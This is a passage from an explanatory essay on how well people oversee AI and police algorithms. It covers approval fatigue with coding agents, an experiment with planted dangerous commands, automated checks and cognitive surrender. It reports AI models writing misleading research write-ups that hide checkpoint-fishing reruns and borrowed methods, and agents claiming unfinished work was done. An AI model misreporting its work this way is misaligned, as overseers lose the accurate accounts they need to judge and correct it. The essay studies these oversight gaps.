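| Errors rarely come to light | A federal agent may never hear that a search found nothing | 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code |
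| Holding things up brings blame | A chief inspector feared blame for not acting on a score | Not measured |

There are only arguments about who gets blamed, and no empirical evidence. Stanley (2025), in *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, expects employers to demand a pace that leaves no time for checking, then blame the worker when something goes wrong.

Developers who reviewed code carefully didn't necessarily take the same care with commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance.

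Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample isn't representative. The researchers also discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

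The developers paid more attention to whether the agent was doing the right job than to whether its commands were risky. When asked why they stepped in during a task, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was about to run a risky command.

### Do people approve more as they gain experience?

Anthropic studied how people's use of its coding agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development* reports that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

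Anthropic interprets this as people changing strategy, from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That would be real supervision. But people who have switched off approvals can object only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if they object no more often than before. The interruption rate, like a police override rate, also doesn't show whether people interrupted the right actions.

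The growth in automatic approval also has several possible causes. Anthropic's own report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes it as a gradual build-up of trust, but adds that the default settings required approval for each action and some users may just have changed them to suit their preferences. Cautious users may also have stopped using the agent, leaving the more trusting ones.

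A later experiment tested people's attention with planted errors, which no police force seems to have done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

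This is the clearest evidence so far that checking fades with use, though it covers one session rather than years. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. The testers also had no project of their own at risk.

Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports both totals and the number of commands on which people and software disagreed. The other figures are calculated from these by subtraction.

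| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the software caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. This rests on only six cases, but it suggests that people and software tended to miss the same commands, presumably because these looked harmless. When that happens, a human reviewer adds much less protection than the two catch rates would suggest.

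Anthropic had an interest in this result because it used the experiment to justify replacing the prompts with the automated check. It doesn't report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the experiment, even though a program that blocked everything would score 100%. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

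Many users had already weakened the human check themselves. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Like the officers who put the PRECOBS handout in a back pocket, these users had stopped reviewing each output.

Claude Code users rejected only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, and users may reject some because they have changed their minds. But plans also come up less often, and they concern what users want, which users are well placed to judge. If these differences explain even part of the gap, that is good evidence that working conditions affect how carefully people check.

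### Why greater accuracy cuts both ways

More capable AI should make fewer errors on any given task, but its overseer will then have less practice at finding them and less reason to look. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and gets 5% of them wrong. An overseer who expects errors catches 60% of them, so 200 get through. If a better version gets only 0.5% wrong, and the overseer relaxes and catches 10% of the errors, 45 get through.

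In this invented example, the better agent does less harm even though supervision has nearly stopped working. But if an unfamiliar task or a deliberate attack pushes the error rate back up to 5%, the relaxed overseer will let 450 errors through.

The remaining errors will also tend to be harder to spot, because the obvious ones are easiest for developers to remove. The 116 commands that got past Anthropic's automated check may be an example.

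Overseers could adjust how closely they check each new model if they knew how reliable it was. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. And in some kinds of work, errors aren't yet rare. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

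### When the overseer reads only the report

Unlike a police risk score, an AI agent's work often comes with a written assessment of how well the software did its job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment from October that shows why this matters. Two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips to invent a better way of training AI. Researchers compared the models' methods with a recent human one that the models had never seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

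The models' write-ups made the work look better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look like an improvement by chance. If a method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score. The transcripts show that both models recognised this problem. Fable 5 described the reruns there as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing methods behind their supposedly new ideas.

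Owen and Bye don't think the write-ups were directly untrue, so an overseer could have checked them sentence by sentence, found each statement accurate, and still reached the wrong conclusion. The missing information was in the transcripts and the records of the training runs. The Dutch police managers who received a single slide had the same problem, because the slide didn't show how little of the advice came from the algorithm.

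The experiment covered one task, and newer models have since replaced the two it tested. One of the newer models, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which was apparently in its training data, and its write-up didn't mention this either. The problem seems to extend beyond research. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. The police evidence probably understates this risk, because the older police tools didn't write accounts of their own work.

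### Officers who use generative AI

Police now receive this kind of text too. Some departments let officers use a language model to draft reports from body-camera audio, and vendors offer tools that summarise case files and suggest leads.

*AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) argues that such tools help police avoid responsibility for their mistakes. Its first example is Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom police arrested in July 2025 after face-recognition software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. She had never been to North Dakota and could prove she was in Tennessee at the time. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. Police in North Dakota admitted "a few errors", including reliance on a partner agency's AI tools.

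Vagle argues that AI tools don't show how they reach an answer and present it as the best one, so officers learn less about both the tool and the case. In his account, officers then accept the answer with little scrutiny, which he calls "cognitive surrender", and the department can blame the software when the answer turns out to be wrong.

The essay contains no new measurements of police officers. Its main case also gives little support to the claims about language models, because face-recognition software doesn't write fluent prose or flatter its users. The Lipps case is also less clear than Vagle makes it sound. He first writes that nobody knows how much the police did to corroborate the match, but later says her arrest was based "entirely" on the software's error.

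Experiments support the idea of cognitive surrender, though they did not involve police. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people logic puzzles and, in most cases, an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant's answers were right. In the first experiment, people with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when they were wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors.

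On these figures, access to the assistant improved people's results as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ 40). Surrender can therefore be a sensible habit for someone solving puzzles. It is harder to defend in policing, where an error harms the suspect rather than the officer who saved the effort.

Incentives also seem to weaken the habit. In a later experiment that rewarded correct answers, people rejected 42% of the faulty advice instead of 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw told PsyPost that the puzzles demonstrate the effect cleanly but don't fully capture how people use AI.

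Language models may also produce the answers officers want. Laperruque (2026), in *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, suggests that investigators will rely more on summaries that confirm their suspicions, and that the tools could adapt to this preference. He presents this as a risk and doesn't claim that anyone has observed it in police work. If it happens, a summary that supports an officer's suspicion will no longer be independent evidence for it.

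The best-known report-writing tool, Axon's Draft One, makes this hard to investigate. Laperruque says its design avoids recording which parts of a draft officers change, so an auditor can't tell how often they correct it. According to Stanley, the tool can also insert nonsense sentences that an officer should notice and delete, but departments often don't use this feature. A department that turned it on and counted the nonsense left in finished reports would learn something about how carefully its officers read the drafts.

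### Checks that don't depend on attention

Mathematicians can check AI's work without relying on a careful reader. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If even one step in a million is invalid, the program rejects the proof, however convincing it looks.

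A person still has to check that the formal theorem means what everyone thinks it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that there is no largest prime number but mistakenly writes that for every number there is a larger number. The program will accept a correct proof of this statement, even though the statement isn't about primes. Still, reading a short theorem is far easier than reading a proof of several hundred pages.

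A program could check parts of some police and agent decisions in a similar way, but its results would be only as reliable as the records it used.

| Decision | What a program could check | What a person would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending score | Whether the software used the prisoners' formula only for prisoners | Whether the formula predicts reoffending well |
| Live face alert | Whether the courts have already dealt with the case | Whether the two faces match |
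| Arrest after a face match | Whether the file contains any other evidence | Whether that evidence is convincing |
| Agent's command | Whether it affects only permitted files | Whether the user wants the result |
| Agent's research result | How many runs produced the reported score | Whether the idea is new or useful |

The first check would have exposed the Dutch probation service's swapped formulas. But "a woman in danger" and "a suspicious journey" have no formal definition, so nobody can prove that VioGén's score or a Border Patrol flag is right. Officials in Xinjiang often had the facts right, and a program that confirmed those facts would have approved the detentions.

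Automated checks on coding agents have a similar limit, because a program can check an agent's work only against what someone has written down. The developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task. Formal checks can save people from reading thousands of commands, but someone still has to say clearly what they want and check whether they got it.

When neither a person nor a program can reliably catch an error in time, it helps if someone can undo the action. Developers were asked what would make them give agents more freedom, and more than half of their answers called for actions that are limited, visible or reversible. A programmer with a backup can restore a deleted file, but police can't give back months spent in jail. They could, however, let a flag trigger only easily reversed steps, such as opening a file, and require separate evidence before a stop or an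 arrest.
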